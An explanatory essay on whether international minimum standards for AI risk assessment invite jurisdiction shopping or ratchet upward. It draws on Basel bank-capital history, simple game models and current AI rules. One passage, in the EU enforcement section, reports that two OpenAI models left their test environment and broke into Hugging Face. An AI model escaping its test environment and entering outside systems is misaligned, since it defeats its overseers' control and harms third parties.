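# Do minimum international floors for AI safety invite arbitrage or ratchet upward?

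## What is an international minimum standard, and what exists for AI?

An international minimum standard, usually called a floor, is a requirement that a group of states agree not to go below, while each stays free to ask for more. Governments have agreed on floors for bank capital, working conditions, aircraft safety and pollution from ships. For artificial intelligence, the idea is that countries would agree on the least a developer must do to find out whether an advanced model could cause severe harm, and each would then write that minimum into its own rules.

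The case for an international minimum standard has grown more pressing as models have improved. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) cite models that found and exploited unknown software flaws and entered outside databases without permission. Such a model can do damage in countries where its developer has no office and no legal duties, so a country's own rules only partly protect its citizens.

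It is less clear whether a floor would help. Companies may find ways around it, and governments may treat the minimum as all that is required. The floor may also rise over time, as states that exceed it lead others to do more. Some of the fullest evidence on which of these happens comes from banking, where regulators have had a common floor since 1988.

### What a floor is, and what it is not

Suppose several countries want developers to test new models for their ability to break into computer networks. Under a floor, every country requires at least one agreed test, and any country may add others. Under full harmonisation, every country applies the same rule, and none may be stricter. Under mutual recognition, each country keeps its own rule but admits any model that another member has approved. A ban forbids an activity outright. The European Union's AI Act bans some practices, including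 systems that manipulate people and certain forms of social scoring, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

States can agree on a floor more easily than on full harmonisation, because strict countries give up nothing and lax ones only have to reach the minimum. But rules above the floor still differ between countries, and a company that can choose between countries can exploit the differences.

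| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory arbitrage | Arranging a business to face lighter rules without a matching fall in risk | A bank moves loans to a separate company outside the capital rules, but still bears the losses |
| Jurisdiction shopping | Arbitrage by choosing the country in which a firm has its base, trains models or releases them | A developer trains its next model in a country with no testing rule |
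| Ratchet | A process in which standards rise and are then hard to lower | States raise a minimum after a crisis, and no government wants to be the one that cuts it |
| Downward ratchet | The reverse: standards fall and are then hard to raise | One large country drops a test, its rivals follow, and nobody restores it |
| National discretion | The freedom that a common standard leaves each state in how and when to apply it | One state applies a rule to all its banks, its neighbour only to the largest |
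| Over-compliance, or gold-plating | National rules stricter than the agreed floor | The floor is 8% and a country asks its banks for 10% |

### A worked example: the capital ratio

Banks lend mostly other people's money. A bank's capital is, roughly, the part that belongs to its owners, and it takes the losses first when borrowers fail to repay. To judge whether a bank has enough, supervisors divide its capital by its risk-weighted assets, which are its loans and other assets, each multiplied by a percentage that is meant to reflect its risk:

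capital ratio = capital ÷ risk-weighted assets

The 1988 agreement set minimum capital at 8% of risk-weighted assets. A $100 million corporate loan with a weight of 100% adds $100 million to those assets, so the bank needs $8 million of capital. A mortgage book of the same size with a weight of 50% adds $50 million, so the bank needs $4 million.

A floor of this kind depends as much on agreement about measurement as on the headline figure. Suppose the bank may calculate the weight with its own statistical model, and the model gives the mortgages a weight of 20%. The capital it must hold against them drops to $1.6 million, and the bank still meets the 8% minimum, even though the borrowers are the same.

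The international floor for banks comes from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a body of central banks and bank supervisors. The central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a group of rich economies, set it up at the end of 1974 after the German bank Herstatt failed, according to the Bank for International Settlements' *History of the Basel Committee*. It now has 45 member institutions from 28 jurisdictions. Its members intended the 1988 accord to make the banking system more stable and to remove the competitive advantage of banks whose home countries required less capital. The Committee cannot fine a bank or overrule a parliament, and its standards bind a bank only once a legislature or supervisor has written them into national rules. Under the Committee's Charter, members agree to implement the standards in full for their internationally active banks, and they may go further.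 Almost every country with internationally active banks, member or not, eventually introduced the 1988 framework.

### What an AI floor would contain

AI risk assessment is the testing and analysis a developer uses to judge whether a model could cause severe harm. It has no agreed number comparable to the Basel accord's 8% minimum capital ratio, so negotiators would have to assemble a minimum standard from several parts.

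An international floor would need to specify which models it covers. A rule for every model would burden the developers of thousands of harmless ones. The EU's main threshold is the number of computing operations used in training, which a developer can estimate in advance and a regulator can request. This is a rough guide, since a model below the threshold may still be dangerous. A rule that applies only when a product reaches the market also misses internal deployment, which is a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without public release.

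Negotiators would also need a list of dangers, and existing lists only partly overlap. The EU's list, as Xinhua reported it in July 2026, covers cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights. Two months later, a group of American companies pledged to watch for cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and for models that hack systems in unintended ways. A government could work through one list in good faith and still neglect the danger that most worries another government.

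The developer, an outside auditor or a government laboratory could run the tests. The developer knows the model best but has the most to lose from a bad result. An outside auditor is more independent, though the developer usually pays for the audit. A government laboratory avoids both problems, but it needs deep access to the model and skilled staff, whom many countries would struggle to supply. The developer might publish its results or send them in confidence to its own government. For an international floor, governments also have to share some information with each other, because otherwise none of them can tell whether the others are complying.

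The hardest part of a minimum standard is deciding what happens after a bad result. A bank that falls below its minimum has to raise capital or shed assets. An AI developer might have to repair the model and test it again, restrict who can use it, or keep it off the market. The strictest recent proposal on this comes from Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's technology minister, and Rebecca Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026), they want developers to release new systems only after independent tests against agreed thresholds for what the systems can do.

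Their proposal would fix a result, as the capital ratio does. A weaker kind of floor fixes only a procedure, requiring every developer to test, record the results and take suitable measures. Two countries can both meet such a floor even if one allows the release of models that the other would have stopped. Most of what governments and companies had put in place by December 2026 is procedural.

### The EU AI Act

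The most detailed binding rules are in the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. Its heaviest duties for models fall on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A general-purpose model can do a wide range of distinct tasks. The definition accompanying artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* describes systemic risk as a risk that arises from the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models and significantly affects the EU market, because of either the models' reach or actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

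In practice, the EU AI Act sorts models largely by how much computation went into training them. It presumes high-impact capabilities in any model whose training took more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) computing operations, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

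Providers of these models must notify the Commission. They must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods. Under *Article 55*, as reproduced by RGPD, this includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to provoke dangerous behaviour. Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks at Union level, and track and report incidents. To show compliance, they may rely on an approved code of practice or a European technical standard. A provider that uses neither must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance.

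These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, the Commission's AI Office can now demand documents (Article 91), evaluate a model and obtain access to it (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93), and require a provider to take a model off the market. Fines under Article 101 can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the same amounts. The 3% limit applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine is €300 million.

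The EU has broad powers to enforce its AI Act but few staff to use them. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the evaluation unit as enforcement began. Days earlier, OpenAI had confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Gao, Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

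The EU AI Act also has a gap in coverage. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. This is a serious omission for a floor on risk assessment, because a model can do damage during testing, as the Hugging Face case showed.

### American state laws and the Joint Commitment

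The United States has no comparable federal statute. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Donald Trump opposes one and Congress is at an impasse. States have acted instead. California's 2025 Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to Ziosi and colleagues. They describe its approach as "trust but verify". Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies gain the power to check the companies' claims.

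SB 53's disclosure duties are legally binding on the companies it covers, but those companies largely decide the substance of their risk management themselves. Ziosi and colleagues defend this approach, arguing that the technology changes too fast for fixed rules and that the evidence the law produces will allow better rules later. A year after the law passed, they still listed basic questions for California to decide, including which companies such policies should cover and how detailed those companies' safety frameworks must be.

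At federal level there is a pledge. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which later reports list as SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon were not among them. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes most of the text, which describes four layers of control:

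- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its makers intend) during training and deployment;
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended";
- an independent committee of the board, which receives reports from all of these people.

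The first layer covers training as well as release, so the Commitment as written applies to models that the EU Act does not cover. The third layer is weaker than it sounds, because an auditor who asks whether controls operate as intended is checking a company against its own intentions. Two companies with very different goals could both pass.

Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and Duball found no announced means of enforcing it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an instruction to the companies to press ahead and police themselves. In early December the White House added dates, which are listed in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By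 31 January 2027 it is to have set its own minimum internal standards for those controls, and it should aim to have its board committee hold a first compliance review. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

Reporters disagree on whether the dates are binding. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, says they are, but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed them. Stan describes the pledges as voluntary, which is more accurate because no penalty or statute backs them.

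### The Dumfries House Principles and the UN dialogue

The newest document, a set of ten principles, is looser still. The Ditchley Foundation, a British body that runs private policy conferences, published it on 4 December 2026. The principles grew out of a September meeting at Dumfries House in Scotland, to which King Charles III had invited AI leaders. According to LaCasse, the principles say that developers should build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and keep humans in control. Other principles concern fairness, dignity and the environment. People from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon took part.

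LaCasse thought it unclear whether the principles bind anyone. The Ditchley Foundation's own announcement, *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), strongly suggests that they do not, since it says their aim is "not to prescribe a regulatory system". They also carry no penalties. Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) argues that they are useful because they give critics a public text to quote back at the companies later. That has some value, but a principle such as prudence at the frontier includes nothing that a tester could measure.

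The United Nations has the widest membership. Its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva in July 2026 with 170 countries, alongside companies and civil society groups, and a new UN scientific panel presented its first assessment of the evidence. Bogantes Zamora and Finlay, who led the strand on safe and secure AI, have since advocated a common reference baseline for safety. The UN would develop it from existing texts, such as the AI principles of the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries), the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct and the commitments that AI companies made at the Seoul summit in 2024. The baseline is partly meant to show each country where regulatory floors now lie, so that it can decide what to build at home. The Dialogue itself has set no minimum for any developer or state.

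### Is any of this an international floor?

None of this is an international minimum standard yet. The weak legal force of the pledges is only part of the reason, because the Basel standards have no legal force of their own either. But the Basel members agree on a text with a definite minimum and promise one another to write that minimum into national rules. Governments have made a looser promise about AI. In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature, and the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States are among those that signed. States that join undertake to adopt measures for identifying, assessing, preventing and mitigating the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The treaty largely leaves the choice of measures to each state, and it contains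 no test or threshold that the developer of an advanced model must meet. The Joint Commitment ties six companies to one government, and the Dumfries principles involve no undertaking between states. SB 53 applies only within California's jurisdiction, and the UN has no text for its member governments to adopt.

The EU's AI Act comes closest in substance, and arguably the EU has already created a floor by itself. Any developer that supplies the European market must carry out the Act's risk assessments, wherever it has its headquarters, and if it builds one model for the whole world, users elsewhere benefit too. Within the EU, however, the rules for these models are closer to full harmonisation than to a floor, because there is a single rulebook, enforced by the Commission's AI Office. The rules also reach foreign developers only if they choose to sell in the EU, and no other government has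 committed to matching them or has any say if the EU relaxes them. The EU has already postponed another part of the Act, the rules for certain high-risk AI systems, until December 2027.

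## When should a floor be undercut, and when exceeded?

A government that has agreed to a floor still has to decide whether to enforce it. Economists have studied that decision for decades, mostly in banking, and their models differ on whether competition between states lowers or raises standards. The difference comes almost entirely from the models' assumptions, which a small game makes easier to see.

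### A two-state game

Suppose two states have agreed that developers must complete a costly risk assessment before they release a model. Each state can enforce the rule or let its developers skip it. Enforcing it costs a state 5, in delayed products and inspectors' salaries. It also makes dangerous releases rarer, which is worth 3 to each state, because a harmful model can do damage in both.

| | B is strict | B is lax |
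|---|---|---|
| **A is strict** | A gets 1, B gets 1 | A gets −2, B gets 3 |
| **A is lax** | A gets 3, B gets −2 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

If both states are strict, each gains 3 from its own effort and 3 from its neighbour's, and loses 5 by making the effort, which leaves 1. If B is strict, A gets 3 by being lax and 1 by being strict. If B is lax, A gets 0 by being lax and −2 by being strict. A is better off lax in both cases, and so is B, so they end up with 0 each when they could have had 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Signing an agreement doesn't change the numbers in the table, so a promise alone leaves both states just as tempted to be lax.

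Laxity is worth 2 more than strictness in either column, so a penalty of at least 2 on the lax state sustains strictness. (At exactly 2 the state is indifferent, and above 2 it prefers to be strict.) If monitors detect laxity only with probability d, the state expects to lose d × p from a penalty of p, so the condition becomes d × p ≥ 2. A penalty of 4 is enough if monitors catch half of all breaches, but it has to be 20 if they catch one in ten.

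It also matters who imposes the penalty. There is no world regulator, so the most likely enforcer is the other state, and a government that ignores the rule at home can hardly punish another for doing the same. Suppose that only a strict state penalises a lax one, and that the penalty is 3. The game now has two stable outcomes, both strict and both lax. Neither state gains by leaving the first, since it would get 3 − 3 = 0 instead of 1, or the second, since a lone strict state would still get −2. Each government's choice therefore depends on what it expects of the other, and those expectations can be wrong. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes the common belief that Chinese developers work without rules, noting that a mandatory security assessment delayed Baidu's chatbot ERNIE-Bot by roughly six months.

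States also deal with each other year after year. Suppose each stays strict as long as the other does, and turns lax for good after the first breach. A breach then brings 3 once and nothing afterwards, while compliance brings 1 every year. If a government values next year's payoff at a fraction w of this year's, compliance is worth 1 + w + w² + …, or 1/(1 − w), which is at least 3 when w is two-thirds or more. A government that expects a brief lead in AI to settle the contest will give later years much less weight than that. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some experimental support for this worry. Participants based their choices on their opponent's last move and their own position, and those who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. The race was artificial and the participants weren't responsible for a country,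 so the result is suggestive at most.

A reward for strictness works as well as a penalty for laxity. If a strict state gains at least 2 in reputation, perhaps because foreign customers trust its products more, strictness becomes its best choice whatever the other state does, and nobody has to detect or punish laxity. But reputation is often comparative. Suppose a state gains 3, but only when it is stricter than its neighbour. A lone strict state then gets −2 + 3 = 1, which beats the 0 it would get by staying lax. Its neighbour still gets 3 by staying lax and only 1 by matching it, so the neighbour stays lax and benefits from the strict state's efforts. One state exceeds the common practice, but this does not start an upward ratchet.

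The cost of 5 may also overstate the country's loss, because firms' losses are not the same as national losses. If 2 of the 5 is profit that developers had earned only by leaving the public to bear their risks, strictness costs the country 3, and the country loses nothing by being strict alone. In *Global “Level-Playing-Field” Arguments are Invalid*, Admati and Hellwig (2011) rejected the claim that global competition rules out tougher banking regulation at home, when bankers on both sides of the Atlantic were lobbying hard against such regulation.

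### Races to the bottom and to the top

The game so far leaves out firms that can move. Suppose some developers leave a strict state for a lax one, taking business worth 1 with them. The lone lax state now gets 4, the lone strict state gets −3, and the penalty needed to keep states strict rises from 2 to 3. The required penalty grows with the amount of business a lax state can win.

People usually call the feared result of undercutting a race to the bottom, often without saying where the bottom is. Cañón Salazar, Thanassoulis and Tanaka (2025), in *Global financial centre and its regulators*, use the term for competition that drives regulation down to the level that banks themselves would choose. That level is above zero, because banks do not want to work in an unstable financial centre. The paper uses "competitive deregulation" for the milder case, in which regulators go below what they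 would have chosen in a closed economy. In a race to the top, competition pushes national standards upward. In the economic literature, the term usually means that standards rise too high, above the level the states would have chosen together.

In Cañón Salazar and colleagues' model, two regulators each weigh the output that banks bring against the expected losses when banks fail. Only some banks will move to the laxer centre, but any bank can pretend to be mobile, so the regulators cannot tell them apart and each sets one standard for all. Some deregulation can follow, but not a race to the bottom, provided that bank failures are expensive and the regulator's mandate obliges it to limit their cost.

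The most surprising result is that standards hardly move if the mandate of the more growth-minded regulator shifts further toward growth, because its more cautious rival expects to lose the mobile banks anyway and competes less for them. If the cautious regulator's mandate shifts toward growth, both regulators lower their standards. If the same holds for AI, a shift toward growth in the strictest jurisdiction would do more damage than further loosening in a lax one, and the EU's decision to postpone part of its AI Act would matter well beyond Europe. The protection against a full race to the bottom is weaker for AI, however, because bank supervisors have a statutory duty to keep banks stable, while in most countries no authority has a comparable duty for advanced models.

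### A common rule with different leniency

A floor usually fixes one policy and leaves related ones to each state. Acharya (2003), in *Is the International Convergence of Capital Adequacy Regulation Desirable?*, examined a case in which this goes badly. Countries share a minimum capital requirement, but when a bank fails, some central banks close it and others practise forbearance, meaning they keep it going or rescue it.

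Owners who expect a rescue have less to lose from a gamble, so their banks can take more risk and compete harder for business. This puts banks at a disadvantage in a country that closes failed banks, although all meet the same capital minimum. If countries set their own capital requirements, one that rescues failed banks could offset its leniency by requiring more capital, but a uniform rule prevents this. Acharya then assumes that central banks side to some degree with the owners of domestic banks. A central bank that began by closing failed banks therefore becomes more forgiving as its country's banks suffer. The result may be "a regression toward the worst closure policy", even though every country still complies with the common rule.

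This result assumes that the common rule covers only one of two policies that affect risk, and that the regulator cares about its firms' owners. In a hypothetical AI version, two states require the same test of whether a model can break into computer networks, and a model from each state fails it. The first state keeps its model off the market until the developer has repaired it. The second accepts a promise to repair the model later, so its developer reaches customers several months earlier. Developers in the first state complain and its government relents, although both states have run the agreed test throughout.

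For this to happen, developers in the two states must compete for the same customers, which the largest of them already do. Governments must identify with their own developers. They are likely to do so where politicians see AI as a contest between nations, a view developers encourage. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes Google's argument that a "pro-innovation approach" is essential to ensuring that "America's lead endures". Developers must also expect leniency and take more risk because of it. This is harder to establish, but a developer has an incentive like the banker's whenever it keeps the profits from an early release and other people bear most of the harm.

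Acharya's is the banking model that fits AI most closely, since most AI rules so far are procedural and leave the same gap. It is also the most worrying, because checking whether states had adopted the common rule would not reveal the gap.

### Regulators of unequal skill

*Level Playing Fields in International Financial Regulation* (Morrison and White, 2009) assumes that regulators differ in competence, rather than in leniency as Acharya's do. Some bankers are bad at their job, and some will behave recklessly once they have a licence. A regulator can limit both problems by screening applicants before it licenses them and by requiring capital, the same two tools that Morrison and White had already set out for a single country in *The Role of Capital Adequacy Requirements in Sound Banking Systems*. A regulator with a strong reputation for screening needs capital requirements only to discourage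 recklessness, while a less competent one also has to use them as a substitute for screening.

In the model, a level playing field imposes the weakest regulator's standard on the best, and that standard is, unexpectedly, the stricter one. The weak regulator needs a tighter capital rule because it cannot tell good banks from bad. A common rule has to suit the weak regulator, so the skilled regulator must demand more capital than its own banks require, and its banking sector shrinks.

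The common rule can still be worth having when banks and their capital can cross borders. The best bankers then prefer the country with the respected regulator, leaving the other with a smaller and less efficient banking sector. Morrison and White call this cherry-picking. Uniform rules reduce the advantage of the well-regulated country and keep more good banks in the other. The two countries together gain from a common rule if their regulators have similar abilities, because the better regulator then loses little. If the regulators' abilities are very different, the better one loses too much, and each country does better with its own rule.

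The conflict is weaker when banks hold licences in several countries. If regulators award these licences well, where a bank got its first licence does not matter, and cherry-picking harms only local banks that fail to get a second.

The key assumption is that a good examiner can safely demand fewer blunt safeguards, and that the market knows which examiners are good. For AI, a government with a skilled laboratory might study a model closely and clear it for release with a few restrictions. A government without one might insist on a fixed delay, or limit every model above a certain size. A floor designed for the second government would burden the first with rules it does not need. This problem is likely to be worse under a single standard for 170 countries, most of which could not staff a laboratory, than under one for a handful of states with comparable testers.

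The cherry-picking half of the argument applies less well to AI. It depends on developers seeking out a demanding regulator because they value its approval. Developers that sell to hospitals or banks may do this, but there is little sign so far that developers choose where to work based on the quality of the inspectors. The leading developers also resemble the multinational banks in the model, since they sell almost everywhere and several governments can examine the same product.

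### Strictness as a mark of quality

Several countries, including Switzerland, have set bank capital rules above the Basel minimum, which is hard to explain if competition only pulls standards down. Haufler and Maier (2017) offered an explanation in *Regulatory competition in capital standards with selection effects among banks*. Their model has two identical countries whose banks differ in quality, meaning the probability that a project the bank finances will succeed. Borrowers cannot see an individual bank's quality. They know only its home country and how much capital that country requires.

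Capital costs a bank more than deposits, which the state insures. Let R be what a successful borrower repays per unit of loan, k the required share of capital and ρ the cost of that capital. The weakest bank that can still break even has quality

q = ρk ÷ (R − 1 + k)

With R at 1.5 and ρ at 1.2, a capital requirement of 10% drives out every bank with a quality below 0.2. Doubling the requirement to 20%, with R unchanged, raises the cut-off to about 0.34. Borrowers know the worst banks have gone, and because they lose their own investment if a project fails, they will pay more for a loan from the stricter country. Haufler and Maier call this the selection effect and contrast it with the cost effect, which is that capital is expensive. When the requirement is low and borrowers have a lot to lose, the selection effect can outweigh the cost effect, and a country's banks then earn more in total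 after their government tightens the rules.

This explains why a country would have some capital requirement without outside pressure. The race to the top arises because governments also want to spare their taxpayers the bill for failed banks, so they keep tightening past the point at which the cost effect takes over. Beyond that point, a stricter rule in one country shifts lending to the other. Foreign banks profit, but foreign consumers lose because total credit and output fall, and foreign taxpayers lose because weaker banks enter their market and lend more. If governments give banks and consumers equal weight, the losses abroad exceed the gains. Each government ignores that harm, so both set higher standards than they would have agreed on together.

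The calculations also show that one country's strictness has little effect on the other's. In the numerical example, when both governments care equally about banks, consumers and taxpayers, each requires 33.5% capital, a figure not meant to be realistic. If the first government doubles the weight it gives to taxpayers, it exceeds that standard and requires 53.1%, while the second government's requirement rises only to 33.7%. Expected losses for taxpayers fall by nearly half in the first country and rise by about 5% in the second.

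The result would reverse if governments cared mainly about bank profits, as they do in much of the earlier literature. Each government's stricter rules would then benefit other countries, but governments would ignore that benefit when setting their rules, so standards would be too low.

This race could occur in AI only if customers were unable to judge developers individually and so relied on the country of origin. That would be plausible with thousands of similar firms, but only a few companies build the most capable models, customers know them by name, and many buyers can run their own tests. Haufler and Maier also consider the case where banks advertise their quality by holding far more capital than the law requires. A higher minimum still helps in that case, because it narrows the gap between ordinary and exemplary banks and makes it cheaper to join the better group. A floor on AI testing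 could have a similar effect if it brought careless developers within reach of a standard that buyers already reward.

The more serious obstacle to applying the banking model to AI is where the harm falls. In the banking model, each country's taxpayers pay for the failures of its own banks, so a strict country protects itself and pushes some risk onto its neighbour. AI models can cause harm across borders, so one state's strictness mostly helps the others, as in the two-state game. States that act alone will therefore do too little. Haufler and Maier's reasoning could still apply to harms that stay close to home, such as those from a faulty system in a national health service.

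### A floor below current practice

The banking models leave out which firm a floor should bind. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) examines this question for AI. In its model, a developer builds a general-purpose system and makes it safe to some degree. A second firm adapts the system for a particular use, such as medicine, and may make it safer. The two firms share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the final product.

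A simplified model shows how a floor can lower safety. Suppose a developer and a second firm each earn an amount equal to the product's final safety level, and each pays the square of whatever it adds to that level. Without regulation, each adds 0.5, the product reaches 1.0, and each makes a profit of 1.0 − 0.25 = 0.75. Now a regulator requires the second firm to deliver a safety level of at least 0.9, slightly below the current level. The developer adds nothing, since the law will force the second firm to supply the full 0.9. The second firm does so because a profit of 0.9 − 0.81 = 0.09 is better than none. The developer's profit rises from 0.75 to 0.9, and the product's safety falls from 1.0 to 0.9.

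A floor on both firms avoids this. If the developer must reach 0.6 and the final product 1.2, each firm adds 0.6 and earns 0.84, more than it earned with no rule, and the product is safer. Neither firm would have gone that far without the rule, because neither could rely on the other to do its share. Laufer and colleagues found the backfiring effect across a wide range of settings, but it depends on a developer that would have invested in safety voluntarily and on a floor that binds only the downstream firm. The EU AI Act puts duties directly on the developers of the most capable models, which removes the easiest way for them to shift safety work downstream. They could shift it that way again under an international floor that covered only particular uses of AI and left developers out because governments could not agree on how to treat them.

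## Did the Basel floors raise bank capital?

Large banks reported higher capital ratios in the years after the 1988 accord, and regulators made them hold more and better capital after the 2008 financial crisis. The 8% minimum has never fallen. This looks like an upward ratchet, but between the two rises the biggest banks' assets grew much faster than their capital, even though the floor was in force throughout.

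### From Herstatt to the 1988 accord

Herstatt, the bank whose failure led to the creation of the Basel Committee, lost heavily on currency trading, much of it through a subsidiary in Luxembourg, according to Esho, Farag and Reynolds of the Committee's secretariat in *Bank regulation and supervision* (2025). Capital rules had little to do with the failure. Supervisors first had to settle who was responsible for a bank's foreign offices, which they did in a 1975 agreement called the Concordat. In 1978 the Committee recommended that supervisors assess each banking group as a whole, partly so that banks would gain nothing by setting up subsidiaries in countries with lower capital standards. But countries defined capital differently and required different amounts of it, so a group's figures were hard to add up without a common measure.

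The Latin American debt crisis of the early 1980s made bank capital an urgent concern, because the capital ratios of the main international banks were falling as their risks grew. The political scientist Thomas Oatley writes in *The Dilemmas of International Financial Regulation* that the nine largest American commercial banks had lent 140% of their capital to Mexico, Argentina and Brazil. None of the three countries could keep up its payments. The American government wanted the International Monetary Fund to lend to the debtors, which required $8.4 billion from Congress. Congress agreed, but demanded higher capital requirements for American banks in return.

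The banks objected that they were already losing business to foreign rivals, especially Japanese ones, whose home regulators required less capital. Congress responded by tying the higher requirements to an international agreement. In 1987 American and British regulators reached their own deal, with the threat that they might shut out banks from countries that did not adopt similar rules. Walter (2014), in *The political economy of post-crisis regulatory response*, describes the pressure as partly coercive and aimed especially at the regulators of thinly capitalised Japanese and French banks. The Basel Committee published a draft in December 1987 and the final accord in July 1988, to be met by the end of 1992.

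The United States and Britain could exclude foreign banks from New York and London, which was the kind of penalty needed in the two-state game. Both governments were already willing to regulate their own banks strictly.

### Shared safety or a burden on rivals?

Political scientists have read the accord in two ways. Ethan Kapstein's *Governing the Global Economy* (1994) treats it mainly as cooperation for a shared good. A common minimum lets every country gain from safer banks without having to burden its own banks before other countries do.

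Oatley and Robert Nabors offered the opposite reading in a 1998 article, *Redistributive Cooperation*. They argued that American politicians wanted to satisfy voters by tightening the rules without making American banks less competitive, so they imposed part of the cost on foreign banks. Oatley argues that national regulators could handle any new problems created by financial integration, given some agreement on who supervised whom. On this reading, the purpose of the accord was to level the playing field, and safety was at best a by-product.

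The redistributive reading explains the timing better, because Congress had a reason to seek an agreement when it did, and the threat of exclusion would have been unnecessary if every government had seen the accord as a gain. It explains the outcome less well, because Japanese and European negotiators won significant concessions, and Japanese regulators used the accord to overcome opponents at home. Banks could also count 45% of the unrealised gains on their shareholdings as a secondary form of capital, which made Japanese banks look better capitalised until the Tokyo stock market fell. A decade later, the Committee's own researchers found no persuasive evidence either way on whether the accord had made competition between banks in different countries fairer.

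Congress wanted safer banks, which was compatible with the banks' wish that their rivals face the same costs. An industry that expects strict rules at home has a reason to want them everywhere, so a domestic opponent of regulation can become a supporter of an international floor.

### Capital after 1988

The fullest early assessment is *Capital Requirements and Bank Behaviour* (Jackson, Furfine and colleagues, 1999), a study for the Basel Committee that drew on more than 130 research papers. The average ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets at major banks in the Group of Ten countries rose from 9.3% in 1988 to 11.2% in 1996. It rose much more in countries whose banks had started near or below the 8% floor than in those whose banks already had plenty of capital, as one would expect if the floor was having an effect.

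Banks can raise their capital ratio by adding capital or by cutting their risk-weighted assets. The study counted 96 cases, each covering one country's banks in one year. Capital rose in 88 of them, and in 70 of those the banks' risk-weighted assets grew too. Most of the improvement therefore came from new capital rather than reduced lending. However, the American and Japanese downturns of the 1990s may have been worse because banks short of capital lent less.

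Jackson and colleagues did not credit the accord with the whole rise. Investors may have pushed banks to hold more capital anyway, and a published common ratio made weak banks easier to spot. British and American supervisors were setting higher requirements for individual banks. The United States had also introduced formal minimum ratios in 1981, seven years before the accord. Every large bank came under the new rule at about the same time, so there was no comparable group of banks without it.

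Researchers tried to get round this by comparing weak banks with strong ones. The usual model assumes that a bank closes some fraction of the gap between its actual capital ratio and its target each year:

change in ratio = α × (target ratio − last year's ratio) + random error

A bank with a ratio of 7% and a target of 9% that closes a quarter of the gap each year (an α of 0.25) raises its ratio by half a percentage point in the first year. The test is whether banks close to the regulatory minimum raise their ratios faster than other banks. A study of 94 British banks between 1989 and 1995 found that they did, by an extra 0.44 percentage points a quarter. A study of 154 Swiss banks found a statistically significant but very small effect. American banks classed as undercapitalised in the early 1990s raised their ratios by between two and eight percentage points a year more than well-capitalised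 ones, but by then a 1991 law required supervisors to act whenever a bank fell below set levels.

Even these comparisons don't establish that the requirements were the cause, because investors also press weak banks to rebuild their capital. The review concluded that no study had conclusively shown that requirements make banks hold more capital than they otherwise would. It found broad agreement that weakly capitalised banks rebuilt their capital faster than others in the 1980s and 1990s, and suggested that a clear, actively enforced standard may help investors exert pressure. Evidence is much more mixed on the looser American regime before 1981, when supervisors only indicated how much capital they thought appropriate, and two of three studies found no sign that it worked.

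### Basel II and Basel III

The Committee has made two major revisions to the accord. Both kept the headline minimum at 8% but greatly changed what it meant. Part of the 8% is Tier 1 capital, which can absorb losses while a bank is still operating. The best part of Tier 1 is common equity, the shareholders' own stake, which shrinks automatically with every loss. The part outside Tier 1 can include certain long-term debts, which absorb losses only after a bank has failed.

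| | Total capital | Tier 1 | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basel I (1988) | 8% | 4% | A few broad risk weights, the same for every bank |
| Basel II (2004) | 8% | 4% | Banks may use internal models, with their supervisor's approval; wider supervision and disclosure |
| Basel III (from 2010) | 8%, plus a 2.5% buffer | 6%, plus the same buffer | More common equity, a leverage ratio, liquidity rules and surcharges for the largest banks |

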